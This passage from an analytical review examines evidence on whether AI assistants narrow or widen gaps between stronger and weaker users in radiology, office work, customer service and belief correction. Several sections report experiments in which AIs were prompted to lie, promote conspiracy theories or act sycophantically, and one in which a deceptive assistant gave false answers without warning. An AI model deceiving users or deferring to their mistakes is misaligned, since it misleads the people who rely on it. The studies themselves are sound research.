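The covariance, Cov(u − a, u), measures how closely true benefit goes with true unaided error. Var(u) is how much the radiologists' true unaided error varies, and Var(e) is how much variation luck adds to their scores. If benefit is unrelated to skill, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still Var(e) / (Var(u) + Var(e)), the share of the variation in scores that comes from luck. If that share is 30%, a useless AI system will appear to remove 30% of the gap.

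Split sampling removes Var(e) from the numerator but not from the denominator, where it makes the slope look closer to zero than it is. Yu and colleagues scaled their estimate up to compensate.

When they used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, the slope was 0.357 and highly significant. Each extra point of unaided error seemed to add roughly a third of a point of benefit. When they used separate cases, the slope was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The table shows the average benefit at five levels of unaided error.

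| Unaided error | Benefit, same cases | Benefit, separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second lowest | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Middle | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Second highest | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.41 | −0.42 |

AI seems to make the best radiologists worse by more than a point when the analysis uses the same cases. Most of that harm disappears with separate cases, and what remains could easily be chance. The worst radiologists also no longer appear to gain anything.

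The false result would have been easy to believe because it was close to other estimates. A slope of 0.357 implies that AI shrinks the gap in error to about 64% of its original size, and the advice formula and Caplin and colleagues' experiment gave similar figures for accuracy. That experiment avoided the problem by using separate sets of photographs.

### Which findings survive

Regression to the mean casts doubt on any study that sorts readers by their unaided scores and then measures their improvement from those same scores. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with and without an AI system called PanDerm. Accuracy rose by 17% among clinicians of low competency, 12% among those of medium competency and 6% among those of high competency. Regression to the mean can't explain this pattern if competency means training or performance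 on an earlier test. But if it means accuracy on the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, some of the pattern would have appeared even if the AI hadn't helped.

Comparisons by training grade avoid this error because a doctor's grade is set before the study begins and doesn't depend on luck with the test images. The error therefore doesn't explain the larger gains for junior doctors in Zhang and colleagues' review or for non-dermatologists in Krakowski and colleagues' review, although small groups and second looks remain a problem.

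Years of experience are also fixed in advance, yet they predicted nothing in Yu and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that all the participants were radiologists, who probably differed less in skill than dermatologists and medical students do. That would leave a smaller gap to narrow and make any narrowing harder to detect. The AI's average benefit was also small, at less than a tenth of a point. If the radiologists mostly kept to their own judgement, then under the advice formula the gap between them would hardly change.

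A statistically nonsignificant result doesn't show that the true slope is zero, and Martin's reanalysis found tentative evidence that weaker radiologists gain slightly more. So AI may narrow the gap among qualified radiologists a little, but not dependably enough for a hospital to predict from someone's seniority or past scores whether AI will help them. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with the AI system on cases typical of the hospital's patients before deciding who should use it.

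## Skilled and unskilled workers using AI for writing, analysis and service

A radiologist who sees an AI system's probability estimate still has to read the scan, but an office worker who asks a chatbot to answer an email gets a finished reply and can send it unchanged. The chatbot does most of the writing, while the worker tells it what to write and judges whether the result is good enough.

The advice formula fits this kind of work badly. It assumes users have an answer before they see the assistant's, but someone who asks for a draft often has nothing to compare it with, so there are no corrective or harmful switches to count. The formula also assumes everyone gets equally good advice, but the quality of a draft depends partly on the request. If two workers make the same request and both hand in the same draft unedited, the gap between them disappears. Any remaining gap has to come from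 better instructions, better checking, or parts of the job the assistant doesn't do.

### An office task in Argentina

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) compared how people with different amounts of schooling performed the same office task. The researchers recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished secondary school but completed less than half of any further course, and the more educated group had completed more than half of one. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, with a report attached. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half were randomly given a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded.

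| Found the root cause of the problem | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 49.5% | 84.1% |
| More educated | 64.7% | 88.1% |
| Gap | 15.2 points | 4.0 points |

Both groups improved with AI, so the gap narrowed through levelling up. The overall score, which also covered the proposed solution and the writing, shows the same pattern, with the gap falling from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. Less educated participants with AI did much better than more educated ones without it. Regression to the mean can't explain the result, because the groups were defined by schooling.

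The relative gap in error rates, though, changed little. Without AI, the less educated participants missed the root cause 43% more often than the more educated ones (50.5% versus 35.3%), compared with 34% more often with AI (15.9% versus 11.9%).

In the chat logs, the two groups relied on the assistant about equally, which may explain why the gap shrank so much. Both sent nearly three messages each on average and asked for help with about 61% of the task. Around two-thirds of users asked it to write the reply, and 64% pasted AI text whole into their final answer. But more educated users gave more detailed guidance and organised the conversation better, while less educated users were ten percentage points more likely to paste the text in whole. Cruces and colleagues think these habits help explain the remaining gap, but they didn't assign the habits at random, so people who write good instructions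 may simply be better at the task.

Because participants pasted so much from the assistant, a good answer is weak evidence of the ability of the person who submitted it. Among participants who asked for a lot of help, those who spent less time than average on the task scored about as well as those who spent more. When everyone then answered questions without the assistant, a clear gap between more and less educated participants reappeared.

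### Customer service

Customer service agents are a useful comparison because their employers record their performance before and after they get an AI assistant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who supported a company's business software while the company gradually introduced an assistant built on GPT-3. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, which agents could use, edit or ignore. It increased the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more per hour, while the most skilled fifth didn't improve significantly. The most skilled agents also resolved a slightly smaller share of issues, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

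Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spreads the best agents' habits to less skilled agents. It had learned from past conversations, and after agents began using it, the messages of less skilled agents became more like those of skilled ones. For the best agents, it mostly suggested what they already did. They may also have found the suggestions distracting, or accepted an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

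The company's managers decided who got the assistant first, so this was not a randomised experiment. The effect on speed was about the same when the researchers allowed for those decisions. Sorting agents by earlier performance can also make weaker agents seem to gain more than they did, through regression to the mean, but the researchers found no strong sign of this. Their comparison by length of service is more convincing because it doesn't sort agents by performance. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions per hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

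*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba with 5,940 agents who had less than a year's service. About half received an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution only at the start of each chat. Access raised the average customer rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but had no detectable effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days.

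That small average concealed large differences. The researchers divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings over the previous four weeks.

| Agents' earlier ratings | Estimated effect of access on ratings |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 |
| Second | +0.19 |
| Middle | +0.08 |
| Fourth | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 |

By these estimates, the gap between the top and bottom fifths of agents shrank by about 1.1 points, and roughly a quarter of that came from the top agents getting worse. The top agents' customers were also 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem.

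Ni and colleagues blame a disrupted routine. Agents handle two or three chats at once. On average, those who used the assistant replied faster even near the end of a chat, when the assistant was no longer in use, but top agents did not. When top agents used the assistant, they seem to have spent more time in other chats, often starting on a new customer's problem. They then replied more slowly in the later stages of the original chat, and more customers came back within ten minutes. The weakest agents spent less time in other chats when they used the assistant.

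The researchers also tested other explanations. Top agents used the suggestions in only 18% of chats, against 39% for the lowest fifth, so blind reliance is an unlikely cause. The AI's diagnosis matched the agent's final classification about equally often for both groups, so the top agents probably didn't receive worse suggestions. They also didn't take longer to decide whether to use a suggestion. But the researchers didn't randomly assign switching between chats, and the estimated increase in time away was only weakly significant, so the switching explanation is plausible but not established.

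A more basic problem with the table is that the ratings used to sort the agents also served as the baseline for measuring change. The same practice produced a false result in the radiology data. Comparing each fifth with equally ranked agents who had no assistant would remove the problem. But the controls listed for the regressions cover only the agent and the day, with no separate time trend for each fifth, so it isn't clear that the estimates make this comparison. The estimates are close to the raw changes among agents who had the assistant, whose average rating rose by 0.80 in the lowest fifth and fell by 0.16 in the highest.

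The estimates for actual use are also suspiciously large. They imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise the lowest fifth from about 2.2 to 4.3, above where the top fifth began, while the gain for all agents is only 0.18. Some of the apparent narrowing could therefore come from luck evening out, or from weak new agents learning the job as they would have without the assistant. The decline among top agents has some independent support, because it also appears in repeat contacts and slow replies, which were not used to rank them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small declines too.

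### When stronger workers gain more

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "frontier" is the line between tasks AI can do well and tasks it can't. It is "jagged" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides. According to a summary by Cruces and colleagues, on tasks within GPT-4's ability, the weaker half of consultants improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. On tasks beyond its ability, access to GPT-4 could make consultants perform worse. GPT-4 is an old model, so the experiment is a poor guide to which tasks current models get wrong, but it does show that a bad draft can mislead professionals who would have done better alone.

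An experiment with small businesses found that AI assistance can harm weaker users. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya a business adviser built on GPT-4. Entrepreneurs who were performing well before the experiment did about 15% better with the adviser, while those who were performing poorly did about 8% worse. Regression to the mean would have had the opposite effect, making the weak performers appear to recover.

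The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. According to Otis and colleagues, they differed in which advice they chose and how they put it into practice. This looks like a difference in the ability to tell good advice from bad, although a strong business may also have more money or staff to carry out a good suggestion. An office worker can paste a chatbot's answer into an email, but a business owner has to decide whether a discount or a new advertisement suits the shop's customers, and then carry it out.

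*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of how AI affects the gap between stronger and weaker workers. AI narrowed the gap in seven of them, which covered advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. It widened the gap in the other three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and competitive debating.

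Results can differ even within one occupation. Cruces and colleagues describe three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% and helped less experienced developers more. They also describe a study of more than 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. The second study was not an experiment, and experienced developers may differ in how they adopt the tools, so the findings don't directly contradict each other.

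### Routine work and judgement

One proposed way to reconcile these findings is that AI narrows the gap between workers on routine tasks and widens it on tasks that need judgement. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) argues that AI can give anyone the standard good answer to a routine task. In a harder task, the user has to define the problem, recognise a weak answer and steer the assistant towards a better one, all of which an expert does better. Sycophancy would widen the gap further, because an assistant that defers to its user improves its draft when an expert corrects it but may also accept a novice's mistaken correction.

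An illustrates the argument with two lawyers using the same AI system on a housing discrimination case. The senior lawyer notices that the template relies on the wrong legal theory for her jurisdiction and that the AI has missed an exemption. Her junior colleague accepts the template. The lawyers are invented, so the story explains how amplification could happen without showing that it does. The original evidence is informal observations of about 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, who worked on different tasks and whose results nobody graded blind. An acknowledges that these observations suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

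An also cites the consulting experiment as support, saying that all the consultants gained roughly equally on tasks within GPT-4's ability. That is hard to reconcile with gains of 43% for the weaker half and 17% for the stronger. Benzell and Myers's list also fits the theory poorly, because the gap narrowed in consulting and legal work, which are hardly routine in the ordinary sense. An could reply that the particular tasks were routine enough for the AI. But under the theory, amplification also moves to harder tasks as AI improves, so unless researchers classify the tasks before they see the results, they can make almost any result fit.

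*AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), sets out criteria for classifying tasks. It counts a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: the knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much context it needs. On simple tasks, novices tended to gain more, but on complex tasks the evidence was mixed. This supports the equalising half of An's argument better than the amplifying half. The review doesn't pool the experiments into a single estimate of how the gap changes. Over 70% of them used simple tasks, so a count of studies will tend to make AI look like an equaliser.

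Researchers also disagree about which kind of expertise matters. An claims that subject knowledge, rather than skill at writing prompts, decides who benefits. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, however, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject with either a chatbot or traditional materials, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained from the chatbot. Skill at drawing out, filtering and checking the chatbot's answers did predict it, and participants who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse. Filtering and checking may well draw on general reasoning ability, so a short course in prompting might not teach this skill.

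### What happens as the AI improves

Benzell and Myers offer a more precise explanation than task difficulty alone. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker hands one to the AI whenever the AI would do it better. Whether AI widens or narrows the gap between workers depends on how good the AI is compared with each worker, and on whether people who are good at one task are also good at the other.

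Suppose the job is to draft proposals and then negotiate with clients. In one version of the model, a worker's output is the square root of the product of their drafting and negotiating skills. The stronger worker has a skill of 9 at both tasks, and the weaker worker has 4. The AI can only draft proposals.

| AI's drafting skill | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
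|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 |

At first only the weaker worker benefits from the AI, and the gap narrows. Once the AI drafts better than both workers, both use it, and the difference in output starts to grow again because the stronger negotiator produces more from an excellent draft. With an AI skill of 36, the difference is larger than it was at the start. But the ratio between their outputs falls to 1.5 and stays there, so whether inequality has returned depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the AI could also negotiate at a level of 9 or more, the two workers would produce the same output.

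The gap can also widen from the start. Suppose instead that the stronger worker drafts at 4 and negotiates at 25, for an output of 10, while the weaker one drafts at 9 and negotiates at 4, for an output of 6. An AI that drafts at 9 doesn't help the weaker worker but raises the stronger one's output to 15, so the gap grows from 4 to 9. Benzell and Myers think such mixtures of skills may be common inside firms. A company that hires people of similar overall ability will tend to get some who are strong in one task and some who are strong in another.

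This model can explain both narrowing and widening, but not the losses in Kenya, because it assumes that workers know exactly when the AI is better than they are, so access never hurts anyone. If the weaker worker in the first example wrongly hands the drafting to an AI with a skill of 1, their output falls from 4 to 2 and the difference grows from 5 to 7. Whether workers gain from AI, and how much, depends on its ability relative to theirs and on how well they judge when to use it. The experiments rarely measure either factor for each part of the job, so the explanation fits the pattern of results but hasn't been tested directly.

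Better models should produce fewer bad drafts, so users should lose less by trusting them. For self-contained work such as the email task in Argentina, this would probably narrow the gap in the finished product, since even users who paste everything would hand in a good answer. The gap could widen in jobs that combine a draft with something the AI can't do. Cruces and colleagues accept that the narrowing they found depends on equal access and may weaken or reverse as AI improves. Outside the experiment, more educated workers already use AI more, so some of the people with the most to gain may not be using it at all.

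## Users who start out right, wrong or unsure

Few trainee radiologists or office workers start with a firm false belief about the scan or the café in front of them, but many people have one about vaccines, elections or climate change. When a chatbot's answer is correct, a misinformed user has to give up a false belief to accept it, an uninformed user only has to accept it, and an informed user gains little except confidence. When the answer is wrong, an informed user may give up a correct belief, and an uninformed user may become misinformed.

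### Users who start out wrong

The best-known evidence comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In a three-round conversation of about eight minutes, the AI then answered some participants' evidence and tried to talk them out of the theory. The others talked to it about an unrelated topic.

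In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory with the AI than in the control group. Afterwards, 27.4% of them rated the theory below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Crossing the midpoint is this experiment's closest equivalent to a corrective switch, so the AI corrected roughly a quarter of these misinformed users. Regression to the mean explains little of this, since average belief in the control group dropped by only about 1%. The effect was smaller in the second experiment, at 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, their belief had not risen again.

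These figures come from the original version of the paper, which has since needed correction. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which said that the screening rules in the analysis did not match those in the paper and that the public dataset contained stray rows. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, which still show an average reduction in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The main finding seems to hold, though the 27.4% may change slightly.

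These conversations could be a poor guide to everyday use, because ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to change their users' minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,193 adults, the first using GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when they told the AI to inform rather than persuade, halved the length of its responses, or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the participant. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments, even though the AI still told participants the theory was false.

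So an ordinary factual answer could probably have much of the same effect, as long as it addresses the user's own reasons. The participants had written their reasons down before the conversation began, which someone typing a quick question into a chatbot usually hasn't done.

Some misinformed users are also easier to correct than others. In the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues found smaller effects among people who trusted AI or institutions less, and among those who considered the theory more important to their worldview. For people who called it extremely important, belief fell by only 5.8 points more than in the control group. Such conversations could therefore bring many believers closer to everyone else but have less effect on a smaller group who distrust both the chatbot and the institutions it cites.

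### Why studies of believers cannot measure the gap

All of this evidence is about users who start out wrong. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues excluded 1,828 people because they had not described a conspiracy belief and another 96 because they rated the theory below 50. Those exclusions make sense for a study of debunking, but they mean the experiment can't show what the same AI does to users who don't hold the belief.

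Suppose an AI persuades 27% of a false theory's believers to reject it. The gap in belief between the original believers and the people who already rejected the theory then falls from 100 percentage points to 73. If the AI also persuades 10% of the people who rejected the theory to believe it, the gap falls further, to 63, but a study of only believers would show the same success rate. An AI that researchers have told to argue against a false theory will probably convert few people to it, but ordinary assistants have no such instruction and sometimes make mistakes.

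Later experiments mostly share this limitation. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied people who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). Hopkins, Costello and colleagues recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election (*Dialogues on Democracy*, 2026). The AI reduced their confidence in those claims, and confidence fell most among the strongest deniers. But people with extreme ratings also have the most room to fall, and regression to the mean may explain part of the difference.

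### Groups that include informed and misinformed users

Studies that recruit people regardless of what they believe can in principle measure effects on both informed and misinformed users. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) recruited British voters this way for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They first surveyed 2,499 people after the July 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their choice.

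They then ran an experiment in which 1,147 people rated, on a seven-point scale, their agreement with eight true and eight false statements about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of these topics, chosen at random, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated all the statements again. Ratings on the other two topics showed how much answers change when people simply answer twice.

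Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, and chatbots did about as well as search engines. In the researchers' statistical model, the improvement from research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Luettgau and colleagues treat the two as practically equivalent, but the interval extends beyond the range they had defined as negligible, −0.05 to 0.05, and the difference could be as large as half the effect of research. In a separate trial, chatbots that the researchers had prompted to be sycophantic did about as well as ordinary ones.

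*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, the British government body behind the study, concludes that chatbots left people better informed. That is true on average, but the researchers did not report separate results for people who started out right and people who started out wrong, and the same change in the average can occur whether the gap between them narrows or widens. Suppose an informed voter rates a false statement 2 out of 7 and a misinformed voter rates it 6, for an average of 4. After some research, the average could fall to 3.5 because the misinformed voter moved to 5, which narrows the gap from 4 points to 3, or because the informed voter moved to 1, which widens it to 5.

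Three other studies hint at who gains, but they don't measure the gap in accuracy either. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave Californian voters either the usual digital guide to the November 2024 referendums or a chatbot called BallotBot that drew on the official guide. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions and reduced overconfidence. It also made finding information seem to take less effort for participants who knew less, which could narrow the gap if they go on to look up more.

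In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that gives voting advice, the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge were 2.4 times as high for people who used chatbots daily as for people who rarely or never used them. These gains were self-reported, not tested, and regular users may simply like chatbots more. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) found that, among Americans who used ChatGPT to check claims about climate change, those who accepted the scientific consensus more gave higher credibility ratings. If people act on such ratings, the users who most need correcting will accept fewer corrections.

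### Counting who switched

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 Americans judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. The AI was always right on the factual claims. On those claims, participants were on the correct side 63.3% of the time before reading its response and 80.0% afterwards.

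Participants were wrong at first in 36.7% of their factual judgements, and accuracy rose by a net 16.7 points. The AI therefore corrected at least about 45% of the mistakes, and more if any participants switched from right to wrong. For a typical claim, the accuracy gap between informed and misinformed participants fell from 100 points to 55 or less.

The researchers also classified what happened to each belief, pooling facts and opinions.

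| Change after the AI response | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Strengthened a belief the AI agreed with | 28.7% |
| Stayed the same | 22.1% |
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |
| Kept a belief the AI contradicted, but less firmly | 9.0% |

The AI was always right on the factual claims, so none of the 28.7% came from it agreeing with a false belief about them. The figure also covers opinions, on which the researchers had arranged for the AI to agree with participants half the time. The experiment therefore shows that agreement often makes people surer of what they think, but it doesn't show how often real assistants agree with mistakes.

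The 19.3% who moved away from the AI's position are harder to explain. Some had misunderstood it. Participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of trials, and in three-quarters of those they moved away from its actual position. The table and the overall rates of agreement together imply that in about 5% of all trials, people started on the AI's side and ended up on the other. On the factual claims, each of these was a switch from a right answer to a wrong one after correct advice, which the simple advice formula assumes never happens.

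Responses with more facts, sources and statistics also produced more switches, as did responses in a plain tone rather than one full of phrases such as "I'm not sure". Emphatic responses changed how strongly people held their beliefs but did not clearly produce more switches than hedged ones. People with stronger initial beliefs were less likely to switch, so firmly misinformed users probably gained less than people who had guessed wrong. Wu and colleagues excluded ten participants who scored below 50% on the factual claims. These participants may have been careless, but some may have been the most misinformed at the start.

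### Users who start out right

An informed user has no wrong belief to correct, so the main question is how often they keep a correct belief after the AI gives a wrong answer. Early evidence came from *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, in which DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people political news headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. The AI identified 90% of the false headlines, yet its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT mislabelled them as false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment shows that a fact-checker that catches most false claims can still harm informed users if it is too suspicious of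 true ones.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had seen the evidence themselves with people who hadn't. In three rounds, 917 participants answered questions about news videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible. One group had only the videos. A second also had an AI assistant that was helpful throughout. The third group's assistant was equally helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the last without warning.

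The researchers counted a participant as having watched the evidence if they saw more than half of the passage containing the answer. For the longer videos, they reported the following accuracies and differences.

| Condition | Watched the evidence | Did not watch it | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86.2% | 49.6% | 36.6 points |
| Helpful AI | 93.3% | 85.0% | 8.3 points |
| Deceptive AI (last round) | 81.1% | 17.1% | 64.0 points |

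The helpful assistant removed most of the gap between people who had watched the evidence and people who hadn't by improving the answers of those who hadn't. The deceptive assistant made the gap far wider than it was without AI. Compared with similar people in the videos-only group, those who had watched the evidence gave about 6% fewer right answers with the deceptive assistant, and those who hadn't watched gave about two-thirds fewer. The gap between experienced and inexperienced radiologists followed the same pattern. However, participants in the video experiment chose whether to watch, so those who watched may also have been more careful in other ways.

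The assistants also affected how many people became informed. When people had an AI, 42% of their answers came from asking it without watching the relevant passage. People changed their habits only a little when the AI's answers were false. For short videos, the share of answers where people asked the AI and then checked the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7%. Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 in every group, so people who had accepted a false answer felt about as sure as everyone else.

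Møller and colleagues caution that two rounds of good answers had given participants reason to trust the assistant, and that people may be warier of one that is unreliable from the start. But most people's experience of chatbots is closer to that of these participants. A friendly manner may also increase trust. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong.

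### Users who are unsure

People who don't know the answer to a question can avoid a confident mistake by saying so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI answer is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about films and could always decline to answer. Only some could consult an AI.

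The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would get them wrong. They asked about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, because few people describe such details online, and language models learn mostly from text. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. The stronger models they checked, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to wrong answers, not how often assistants give them.

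The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. All three comparisons are real, but they come from different groups of participants. The fall in "I don't know" answers comes from one early experiment, where it was largest. The accuracy figures pool several experiments, and only one measured confidence. The table shows the three experiments that report both accuracy and "I don't know" answers, for participants with no money at stake. Any answer that was neither correct nor "I don't know" is counted as wrong.

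| Experiment | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no AI | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Study 2, AI on request | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Study 3, no AI | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Study 3, AI on request | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| Study 4, no AI | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 7% | 92% | 1% |

In Study 3, access to the AI added 47 wrong answers per hundred questions. On balance, 30 of these came where people would otherwise have said "I don't know" and 17 where they would have answered correctly. The proportions were similar in Study 4, but in Study 2 the added wrong answers were split about equally between the two groups.

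Still, across these experiments, about two-thirds of the correct answers people would have given on their own disappeared when they had access to the AI. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 20% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that, unlike people in most advice experiments, the film participants could read the AI's answer before committing to their own, so they may never have tried to remember the film details themselves.

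### How an unsure user becomes a misinformed one

An informed user has reason to check a wrong answer because it contradicts something they already believe. Without a conflicting belief, an uninformed user finds the answer plausible and considers the question settled, so they have less reason to look elsewhere. They end up with a false belief, and they hold it with some confidence if the AI's fluency makes the answer convincing.

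In Study 2, people without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and were right 28% of the time, so on average their confidence closely matched their accuracy. People with AI reported 75.9 and were right 10% of the time, which made them overconfident by about 66 points. That fits the definition of a misinformed person fairly well, though nobody asked them again later. Few people have any reason to hold on to a belief about a cartoon turtle, so they might have been much less sure the second time, as Graham's respondents were.

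Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the disappearance of "I don't know" answers can't reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. That doesn't seem to follow, because the participants didn't know the advice was usually wrong. Someone who has found chatbots right about most things could reasonably trust one about a film.

In some of the experiments, participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Under those rules, an unsure person does better by following any assistant that is right more than half the time than by answering "I don't know". More generally, if a mistake does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, following the assistant is worthwhile only when its accuracy is above k / (1 + k). For a question about a medicine where k is 9, the assistant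 has to be right more than 90% of the time. The choice therefore depends on how reliable the assistant is on that particular kind of question, which users usually can't tell.

Participants were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In Study 3, those with access to the AI then asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%, and were right 16% of the time instead of 11%. People with no AI and no money at stake were still right more often, at 28%. The researchers point out that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, the result could be good. When 100 unsure people all accept an answer from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, 90 become informed and ten misinformed.

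The same openness makes unsure users easy to persuade in either direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the researchers allowed the AI to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective than arguing for it. Participants also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that debunked it.

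The participants' own judgement gave them little protection, but a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling the AI to give only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

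## How users' questions and backgrounds change the answers they get

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers controlled the advice, so strong and weak users saw answers of about the same quality. In everyday use, people write their own questions, and the assistant may have information about who is asking, so two people can get answers of different accuracy from the same assistant. The prediction that advice narrows the gap assumes that users get similarly accurate answers, so it may not hold in everyday use.

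The advice formula shows how much less accurate the weaker user's advice must be before the gap stops shrinking. Equally accurate advice at the pooled rates shrank the gap between the 80% and 60% users from 20 points to 13.8. If the assistant is right 67% of the time for the weaker user, instead of 77%, the gap still shrinks, to 16.4 points. Accuracy for the weaker user would have to fall to about 53% for the gap to stay at 20. The threshold is this low only because these users reject most advice that contradicts them. If they accepted all advice, the gap between them would equal the gap in accuracy between the answers they receive, whatever their own ability.

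### Questions worded to fit a belief

Someone who thinks coffee is unhealthy may search for its risks rather than its benefits. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examined this habit in 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one study, participants rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction. These tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. People don't seem to do this deliberately. When 713 people wrote a search about a food or drink of their choice, the correlation was 0.34, but only 8% said they had been trying to confirm their belief.

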